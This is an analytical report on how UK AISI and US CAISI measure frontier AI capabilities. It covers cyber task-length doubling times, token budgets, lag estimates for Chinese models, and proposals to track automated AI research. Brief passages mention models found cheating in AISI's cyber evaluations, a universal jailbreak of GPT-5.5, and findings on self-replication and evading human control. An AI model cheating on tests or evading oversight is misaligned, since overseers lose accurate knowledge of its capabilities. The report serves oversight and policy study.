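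These errors don't cancel out. Weak elicitation makes the test score too low, and simplified tasks make it look more important than it is. If better tools would raise an agent's score from 40% to 60%, AISI has underestimated the agent, but the 60% would still be a score on simplified tasks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that models can do AI research. Unless the testers tried hard to draw out the ability, a low score is also weak evidence that models can't.

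Still, the simplified tasks deserve some weight, because an AI company can delegate parts of its research before agents can do a researcher's whole job. People can choose the questions and give agents the pieces that come with clear instructions and an automatic check. The more research a company can divide this way, the better a score on well-scoped tasks indicates how much it could delegate. AISI could have helped readers judge this by describing even one or two of its AI research tasks, as it had in 2024.

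### "Not a forecast"

In the introduction to the Trends Report, AISI called it plausible that the trend may lead, "in the coming years", to capabilities widely acknowledged as artificial general intelligence, which the glossary defines as a system that matches or surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks. This appears to conflict with AISI's statement, slightly later in the introduction, that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

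Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because calling an outcome plausible only means not ruling it out. AISI gave no probability or date, and it softened "plausible" further with "may". Someone who thinks general intelligence has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within 15 years could agree with AISI's sentence, and so could someone who expects it in 2028. Almost nothing that happens by 2030 could prove AISI wrong, whereas Kwa and colleagues gave a range of years for the month-long time horizon.

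AISI's reason for the disclaimer was that its tests do not capture everything that will determine real-world impact. That is a reason to doubt what a high score would lead to, but not to doubt that scores will keep rising. In its sentence about general intelligence, AISI does extend the charts into the future, since it says "this trend" may lead there. It puts the position better later, when it says that the trends "are not guaranteed to continue" but that people must take seriously the possibility that they will. On the scale of caution this is a *conditional warning*. "The coming years" is too vague to make it a *dated forecast*.

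The UK government wrote in its factsheet that it was preparing for "rapid transformative impacts" on society and national security. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), who directs AISI, described exercises and briefings that the institute had run to help officials plan for emerging capabilities. A government can reasonably prepare for impacts without predicting them, but the right amount of preparation depends on how likely they are, and AISI did not publish an estimate.

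Later evidence gives the disclaimer some support. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the institute had shortened its estimate of the cyber doubling time from eight months to 4.7, so extending the published trend would have predicted too little progress.

AISI's statement about general intelligence also implies that the automation of AI research is plausible within years, though AISI didn't draw that conclusion and the report gives the subject one unlabeled line. AI research is cognitive work, and much of it is software engineering, where models were already strong. A system that matched people at most cognitive tasks would very probably be able to do it.

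If AI systems take over AI research before they match people at most other tasks, a trend from years when people did nearly all the research could underestimate how fast progress will be. AISI attributed past progress to better algorithms, more and better data, more computing power and, recently, the development of agents, but it did not consider what would happen if agents began to supply the better algorithms.

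### What the government announced

The Trends Report covers the automation of AI research, but its publicity left the subject out. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, has headline findings on cyber security, software engineering, biology and chemistry, and the pace of change (the doubling time for cyber tasks). It does not mention AI research automation anywhere. AISI's own website highlighted five findings, on biology and chemistry, cyber, safeguards, the ability to evade human control, and people's use of AI for emotional support. In his review of the year, Beaumont listed rapid growth in cyber, biology, chemistry and software engineering, and mentioned the self-replication benchmark separately.

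The UK government was also firmer than AISI about the future, describing the findings as "not a prediction about the future" and not an assessment of real-world risks today. Its announcement left out the passage on general intelligence and did not mention that AISI had tested AI research. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, praised the work for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the center. A minister who wants to sound sober has good reason to talk about a measured score in biology rather than a possible feedback loop in AI development.

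Transformer's article on the report, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, led with biology and then described self-replication as a particular concern. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, told reporters that AI development "continues to be very, very fast". The story doesn't suggest that AI systems might be starting to speed it up.

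AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and the government announced that it was becoming a regular publication. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition, so as of that date its published trend line for AI research still ended with models from October 2025 or earlier.

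## The UK estimates of how fast cyber task length grows, 2025 and 2026

The only growth rate in AISI's Trends Report was for hacking, where the length of task that frontier models could complete was doubling about every eight months. AISI has since explained how it makes this estimate and revised it to 4.7 months. Two later models performed far above both trends, but AISI declined to announce a third rate. Because this is AISI's best-documented growth estimate, it is a good case for judging how reliable such estimates are and how far they apply to AI research.

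### How AISI measures the length of a cyber task

The estimate comes from AISI's "narrow" cyber suite, a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The full suite had 96 tasks in July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and AISI used 70 of them for comparisons with older results. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of the 70. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten.

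Each task's length is the time a cyber expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to estimate the length of task the model could complete 80% of the time (its 80% horizon). METR usually uses a 50% threshold, so AISI's figures are shorter for the same ability. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

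AISI also limited every attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It chose a low limit to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledged that this understates what recent models can do. Finally, AISI fitted an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models of their time. It described the curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

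### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 80% reliability. The second estimate covers the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AISI kept this estimate internal until May.

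The apparent 70% speed-up over one winter probably overstates the real change. The eight-month figure appeared in a report on models going back to 2022. If AISI fitted it over that longer period, part of the change comes from dropping the slower early years. An outside estimate suggests how large this effect can be. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's software estimates show the same pattern. Their doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, but AISI calculated 4.2 months for the period since late 2024.

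New models may also have contributed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by AISI staff, lists ten models that AISI ran on its narrow cyber tasks. Five of them came out between November 2025 and February 2026.

AISI said it had fitted the curve to only a few models, and to even fewer for its older estimates. To check whether the result depended on any one model, it refitted the curve with single models left out. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. One model is therefore unlikely to account for the result, but the range is not a confidence interval. The check also can't detect an error that affects every model, such as a wrong length for the hardest tasks.

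The two estimates soon diverge. If a horizon starts at *L₀* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

$$L(t)=L_0\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The table applies this to a hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon in mid-2025. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a projection by AISI.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | One hour in mid-2025 becomes, by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 2.8 times | about 5 hours |
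| 5.0 months (slowest when AISI left out one model) | 5.3 times | about 12 hours |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 5.9 times | about 14 hours |
| 4.1 months (fastest when AISI left out one model) | 7.6 times | about 21 hours |

Five hours is less than a working day, and 14 hours is nearly two working days. After another 18 months, task length would reach about 23 hours at the eight-month doubling rate and about 200 hours, or five working weeks, at the 4.7-month rate. The two official estimates were made three months apart, and in late 2025 they would have led to very different answers about how long a British company had to improve its defenses.

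### Two models above both lines

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI wrote that it was unclear whether these results were an isolated break from the existing trend or part of a new, faster one.

Suppose a new model's horizon is four times what the 4.7-month doubling trend predicted for its release date. If this is a one-off jump and growth then returns to its old rate, each later milestone would arrive two doublings (9.4 months) early, and the best model's horizon a year later would still be four times the old trend's prediction. But if the horizon now doubles every three months, it would be about 11 times the old trend's prediction after a year, and the gap would keep growing.

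Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could not show whether growth had sped up, because both arrived in April. Estimating a growth rate takes results from different dates, and two models from the same month are close to a single observation. AISI was therefore right not to declare a new trend. But this left readers with a published doubling time of 4.7 months, even though the two newest models had already exceeded that trend. Anyone who planned around that figure was assuming the slower of the two possible rates.

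A single model can also improve during the testing period, which a chart with one point per model name would not show. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. This version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to work through from beginning to end. It completed one range on 6 of 10 attempts and the other on 3 of 10.

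The estimate is a trend fitted to past data. AISI warned that cyber abilities would keep changing quickly if the pace persisted or accelerated. It gave no dates and said the evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

### Why the curve could be wrong

The suite has too few long tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Estimating a model's horizon depends on seeing where it starts to fail. Without failures on the long tasks, a curve that begins to fall at 15 hours may fit the results about as well as one that begins to fall at 50, so the error bars for both models extend far upward. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*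 (2026), an American expert consultation, likewise concludes that, across the field, cyber abilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them.

The estimate also depends on how long the tasks take humans, and AISI had only a few measured times for those six longest tasks. If experts overestimated the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the estimated doubling time would be too short. Suppose a task listed at ten minutes really takes ten minutes, but one listed at ten hours really takes five. Moving from the first to the second would look like a 60-fold gain, or 5.9 doublings, when it is really 30-fold, or 4.9 doublings. A true doubling time of 5.7 months would then look like 4.7 months.

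Cheating could push the estimate in the same direction. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. If testers count successes that a model reached by cheating, they overestimate its horizon. If newer models also cheat more than older ones, the testers overestimate how fast horizons are growing.

Growth could also slow for reasons outside the test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out a simple model of METR's software trend in which better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computing power. In that model, halving the percentage growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon. AISI's doubling time would then rise from 4.7 months to 9.4, and the hypothetical one-hour model would reach just under four hours after 18 months, instead of 14 hours. However, the forecast assumes that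 progress can't become self-reinforcing through software alone, with AI systems improving the algorithms behind their successors. Because this kind of extrapolation leaves out the automation of AI research by design, it isn't evidence that automation won't speed up progress.

### How much the token limit hides

Until late 2025, testers could cap an agent's token budget with little effect on the results, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. This changed with models released in November 2025, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026 with the security testing company Irregular. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

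AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. Each further gain of that size therefore takes twice as many tokens as the one before. A run with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A low cap saves a testing body money over thousands of runs, but the cost of a single run would not stop a determined user.

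Around the beginning of July, AISI showed in *More compute, more capability* that the token cap affects the growth rate as well as the scores. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For the best models, the larger budget raised the 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. AISI did not convert the steeper trend into a doubling time. If the 4.7-month trend steepened by the same proportion, the horizon would double every 2.9 months, and the hypothetical one-hour model would reach about 70 hours by the end of 2026. These figures are rough because AISI fitted the 4.7-month trend over a longer period.

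The explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks and found that the tokens an agent needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the ones that distinguish a new model from last year's. Token use varies a lot around this trend. Mythos Preview finished tasks of eight hours and more within 2.5 million tokens, which also seems inconsistent with the two-hour horizon AISI gave for the best models at that budget. Failing shorter tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon, and AISI may have changed its fitting method between the two publications, so it is safer not to compare horizons across them.

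A model's horizon therefore depends on the budget it is given in testing. A METR researcher made a similar point in a note (METR, 2026), arguing that when scores rise strongly with spending, a measure of ability has to take the spending into account. AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets for this reason.

Published trends may be too slow by different amounts, because larger token budgets help more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues compared the effect on seven benchmarks. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering, going from the usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 points, though with a margin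 of error nearly as large. Software testers already tend to use large budgets, so their results need a smaller correction than cyber results do. Nobody has published the equivalent comparison for AISI's AI research tasks.

### Results since the summer

AISI's most striking later result can't be placed on the curve. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyber range in every completed run. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had spent five months building and securing the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

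This is clearly progress since April, but nobody can say how many doublings it represents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI could not measure how much harder the new range was. A set-up error had also given the models more initial access than AISI intended, there was no security team to respond, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large improvement in the company's own tests. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easiest level of one suite and from 17% to 39% on the second hardest. Neither model solved anything on the hardest level.

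Thesis9 also reports that AISI had repeatedly revised its forecasts upward during 2026 and saw no evidence that the acceleration was slowing. So AISI does make forecasts, although its May account of the cyber trend did not include one. A forecast that is repeatedly revised in the same direction is usually too conservative, and outsiders could judge by how much if AISI published the old versions.

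Other official bodies have been more outspoken. In June, the cyber agencies of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Both warnings are about cyber-attacks, so neither is evidence of official concern about automated AI research.

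### From hacking to AI research

AISI has published no growth rate for its AI research tasks. There is some case for using the cyber figure to estimate how fast AI research skills are growing, because in both kinds of work an agent has to understand an unfamiliar system, write and run code, keep track of what it has tried over many hours, and recover when an approach fails.

In the December test, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had tended to skip such experiments in AISI's 2024 tests, but the tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

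A cyber task comes with a chosen target and an unmistakable sign of success, whereas an AI researcher has to choose the question and then judge whether a small improvement is real or noise. Models did badly at this kind of judgment when METR had them design new AI evaluations.

In AISI's cyber tests, the system told the agent whether it had completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues tested the value of such feedback on other benchmarks by letting models submit answers repeatedly, with and without being told which were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, repeated attempts added 25 percentage points with feedback and nine without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without, and on FrontierMath the difference was not statistically significant. Feedback probably helped less in the software and mathematics tests because the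 agents could run code and check some of their work themselves.

Some AI research gives quick feedback and some does not. An engineer can measure in minutes whether a change makes a training script run faster, but it takes far longer to learn whether a new training method will improve the next large model. AISI suspected that extra computing power brings smaller gains where feedback is "absent, delayed, or noisy", which fairly describes research on new training methods.

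AISI has been careful about generalizing from its cyber results. In March it said it was an open question whether longer runs also helped outside cyber, and noted that METR's results suggested they might not help on all software tasks. In July it said that readers could not draw inferences about other capabilities from its cyber comparison of open and closed models. Its strongest evidence for a wider trend is that its estimated doubling time for cyber task length, 4.7 months, is close to METR's 4.2 months for software. The two groups used different tasks, so the similar rates suggest that general improvements in the models drive both trends.

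Task lengths can grow at the same rate in different domains and still differ greatly. METR, for example, found much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight. It is reasonable to infer that the length of the coding and debugging tasks AI can complete in AI research has also doubled perhaps every four to five months since late 2024. The cyber results don't measure how fast AI is improving at choosing research questions or judging results.

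How much that gap matters depends on how research time divides up. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing code and running experiments takes 60% of a project and that agents make this part ten times faster. The whole project then takes 46% of its former time, a speed-up of 2.2 times. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 2.5 times while people did the rest at the old pace. The limit would be higher if running more experiments could make up for weak judgment. In some areas it can, because a team that can test a thousand ideas has less need to pick the right ten.

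## The US CAISI evaluations and what remains unpublished

CAISI's public evaluations since 2025 have mostly measured how far Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI fits trend lines to its results, as AISI does, but uses them to estimate the size of the American lead. None of its published tests covers AI research, and it keeps its results on American companies' unreleased models within the government.

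### Five evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. The first, in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates". In December, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

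In the best-known estimate, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), DeepSeek's own benchmark results had put V4 level with models only two months old, although the company conceded a lag of three to six months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek could not easily have trained V4 on their answers.

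In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of about four months. In the fifth evaluation, later in July, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.

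### What the benchmarks test

CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. When it tested GLM-5.2, it dropped abstract reasoning and added a second hacking benchmark, ExploitBench. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, except for PortBench, where it gives the share of hidden checks the model's code passed.

| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
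|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real code | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Software | PortBench | Rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Solve olympiad and research-style problems | 79% | 74% | 75% |
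| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% | not tested |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high-school problems | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | The same | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | The same | 99% | 96% | 98% |

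None of these benchmarks tests machine-learning research, and neither do the older ones CAISI uses to place past models on its charts. SWE-Bench Verified comes closest in subject matter because some of its problems come from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, but fixing a bug in a library is ordinary software maintenance. US AISI had nine machine-learning tasks in 2024, and CAISI has published no results from a successor to them. This leaves a gap in what the public knows about GPT-5.5, which Transformer described as seemingly very good at helping researchers with AI R&D.

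PortBench is the most useful row for judging AI research automation because it tests sustained engineering work, which AI research needs, and CAISI keeps its tasks private. V4 scored 34 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench, but only seven points below it on the public SWE-Bench Verified. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 on PortBench, although it came out two months later and was stronger overall. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Chinese open-weight models may therefore trail by more in the engineering part of AI research than the headline lag suggests.

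### From scores to months

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A low mark can mean a weak student or a hard paper, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)$$

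where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function METR uses for time horizons. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. It then reports ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which every 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by about three.

If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. Every 200-point lead triples the odds, so a model rated 200 points higher has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% chance, and one rated 400 points higher has odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. If the model rated 400 points higher solves a harder task half the time, the formula gives the first model a 10% chance on that task, even if it never attempted it. The method can therefore compare models that did not all take the same tests. CAISI used it to estimate V4's score on the full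 set of hacking challenges from its results on a subset.

CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 at 800. With this 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. The difference is harder to see on easy tasks. If V4 has a 90% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 99% chance. This is one reason their mathematics scores are so close.

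A single rating treats ability as one quantity, so it doesn't show how uneven V4's abilities were. V4 was 460 points behind overall, but almost level in mathematics and far behind in hacking and on PortBench. CAISI gave each domain equal weight, so high-school mathematics counted as much as software engineering. In July it dropped abstract reasoning, a domain in which V4 had done badly, and that may partly explain why the lag fell from eight months to six. The choice of domains probably matters more than sampling error, which CAISI put at 28 points either way for V4, or about half a month at the American frontier's recent pace.

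CAISI did not state how fast the American frontier rose, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If V4 matched GPT-5, the frontier rose about 460 points in the eight months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, the odds of solving a given task tripled about every three and a half months. My estimate uses only two data points, whereas CAISI fitted straight lines through each country's successive best models.

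CAISI fits those lines to past data and does not extend them into the future or discuss where they lead. They would also be hard to use for a forecast. CAISI estimates difficulty from the models' own results, so its ratings do not correspond to a length of job, as a time horizon does. Extending the American line would give a date for reaching 1,700 points, but it would not show whether a model with that rating could do an AI researcher's work.

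The lag in months is also a poor warning of faster progress. If American progress doubled in speed tomorrow while Chinese progress stayed the same, then for the next eight months Chinese models would reach levels that American models had passed before the change. The lag would stay at eight months while the gap in points doubled from 460 to 920. So if automated research began to speed up the American companies, CAISI's headline figure would be slow to reflect it, although the slope of the American line would change sooner.

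The lag is a sensible measure for comparing countries, and Washington uses it that way. In a November report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "near-frontier performance" was helping to drive the models' adoption in the United States. The committee recommended building American alternatives, tracking which models are in use, sharing threat information, punishing the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities, and working with allies.

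### Why the British gap is smaller

In its July comparison of open and closed models, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. CAISI's estimate of the lag was eight months, and most of the difference is probably due to the subject being tested. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks implies a lag of about four months, which is within AISI's range.

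A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If the frontier moves twice as fast in hacking as in other fields, a model that trails by the same number of points in each will be half as many months behind in hacking. The lag is also shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one does, so two institutes that test a few months apart can find different lags even with identical methods.

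The institutes also compare different groups. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. These comparisons are largely the same as long as the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they would differ if there were a strong American open-weight model. Computing budgets may also contribute. CAISI allowed one million tokens per hacking challenge, with input tokens weighted less than output tokens. AISI has found that recent frontier models gain a lot from larger budgets, so a low cap may hide part of their lead.

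Kimi K3's standing against American models depended on the test. It finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, found K3 well behind the leading American models. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in 20 on average.

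Users' votes and hacking tests measure different things, so both results can be right. K3 beat GLM-5.2 and completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes did not use its results to estimate a lag, and their rating for K3 was especially uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

### More than 40 unpublished evaluations

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations of companies' models, including some unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or disabled safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

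CAISI has not published results from its tests of unreleased American models. Anyone with enough computing power can download V4 or GLM-5.2 and check CAISI's work, but only a developer and its invited testers can examine an unreleased model. The public record is therefore fullest for the models that outsiders can most easily test themselves. CAISI's publications do not show whether it tested the unreleased models' research skills.

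In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 evaluations appeared after the reported instruction to pause, so any pause was either short or did not cover Chinese models. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News.

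### The executive order and the withheld framework

The White House's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing scheme.

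The order does not mention AI research automation, and its design would make the subject easy to miss. A model qualifies through its hacking ability, so one that was outstanding at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the two skills overlap enough that a strong research model would probably qualify anyway. The timing of government access is a bigger problem. Developers can ask about models still under development, but the access period is tied to a planned release to partners, and a company that used a model only for its own research might never reach that point.

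The White House finished the framework around the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, which left allied governments unsure whether they might qualify as trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed might stay out because they knew too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

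An official told The Next Web that the government did not have to "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified. The administration also said it was consulting many companies beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had commented on a draft. There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models on them. The case for secrecy is much weaker for rules about who gets access, when, and what happens to the results.

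### Official silence on AI research automation

CAISI and NIST appear to have published no statement on AI research automation. NIST summarizes CAISI's task under the Action Plan as assessing American and foreign AI capabilities, foreign adoption, international competition and security weaknesses. Progress in automated research would fall under capabilities, but the plan does not single it out as a risk. On the public evidence, CAISI does not reach even the lowest grade of concern, *on a test list*. The earlier American test list, in the October 2024 memorandum, did include models that build dangerous models.

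Two bills in Congress would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports about internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, mentions both bills.

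### Proposals to give CAISI the job

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law on the same day as the executive order, proposing that CAISI measure recursive self-improvement. The blueprint describes early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems, but uses the term loosely, for any AI development that AI accelerates. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop measures urgently, with help from developers, academics and security agencies. Developers would share their own measurements, and assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically.

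In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, and that a duty to monitor it can't bind anyone until there is. She also argues that there is a conflict of interest, because the companies under examination would supply the data and help design the measure, which would give them a say in what counts as dangerous. She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

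Fist and colleagues partly address the measurement problem by listing things a company could measure today. These include the computing power used for experiments designed by AI and by people, how often a person reviews or intervenes in delegated work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. None of these measures would establish whether recursive self-improvement had begun, but together they would show how much research a company had delegated, which a benchmark score cannot show.

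Fist and colleagues propose giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, about eight times its reported budget, and placing some of its staff inside AI companies. They also want CAISI to draft guidelines in advance, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and plans for moving researchers and computing power to safety work if a company crosses one. They do not argue that automation already justifies moving those resources. Their proposal is weakest on disclosure, because they want companies to publish the research metrics but advise against requiring it by law. Companies would have the least reason to volunteer the most alarming figures.

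### The argument over voluntary access

Critics of the present system point out that a tester can find a serious problem but have no power to act on it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards in general, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not verify the final version. Transformer acknowledged that the model might be perfectly safe, but argued that the developer should not be the one to decide.

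OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's tests mandatory for the most capable models before public release, but CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan notes that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. She grants that the design avoids giving one government body a veto over what companies publish, and that disclosure combined with liability may work for most risks, but liability comes too late for a catastrophe. Anthropic's rival proposal, modeled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

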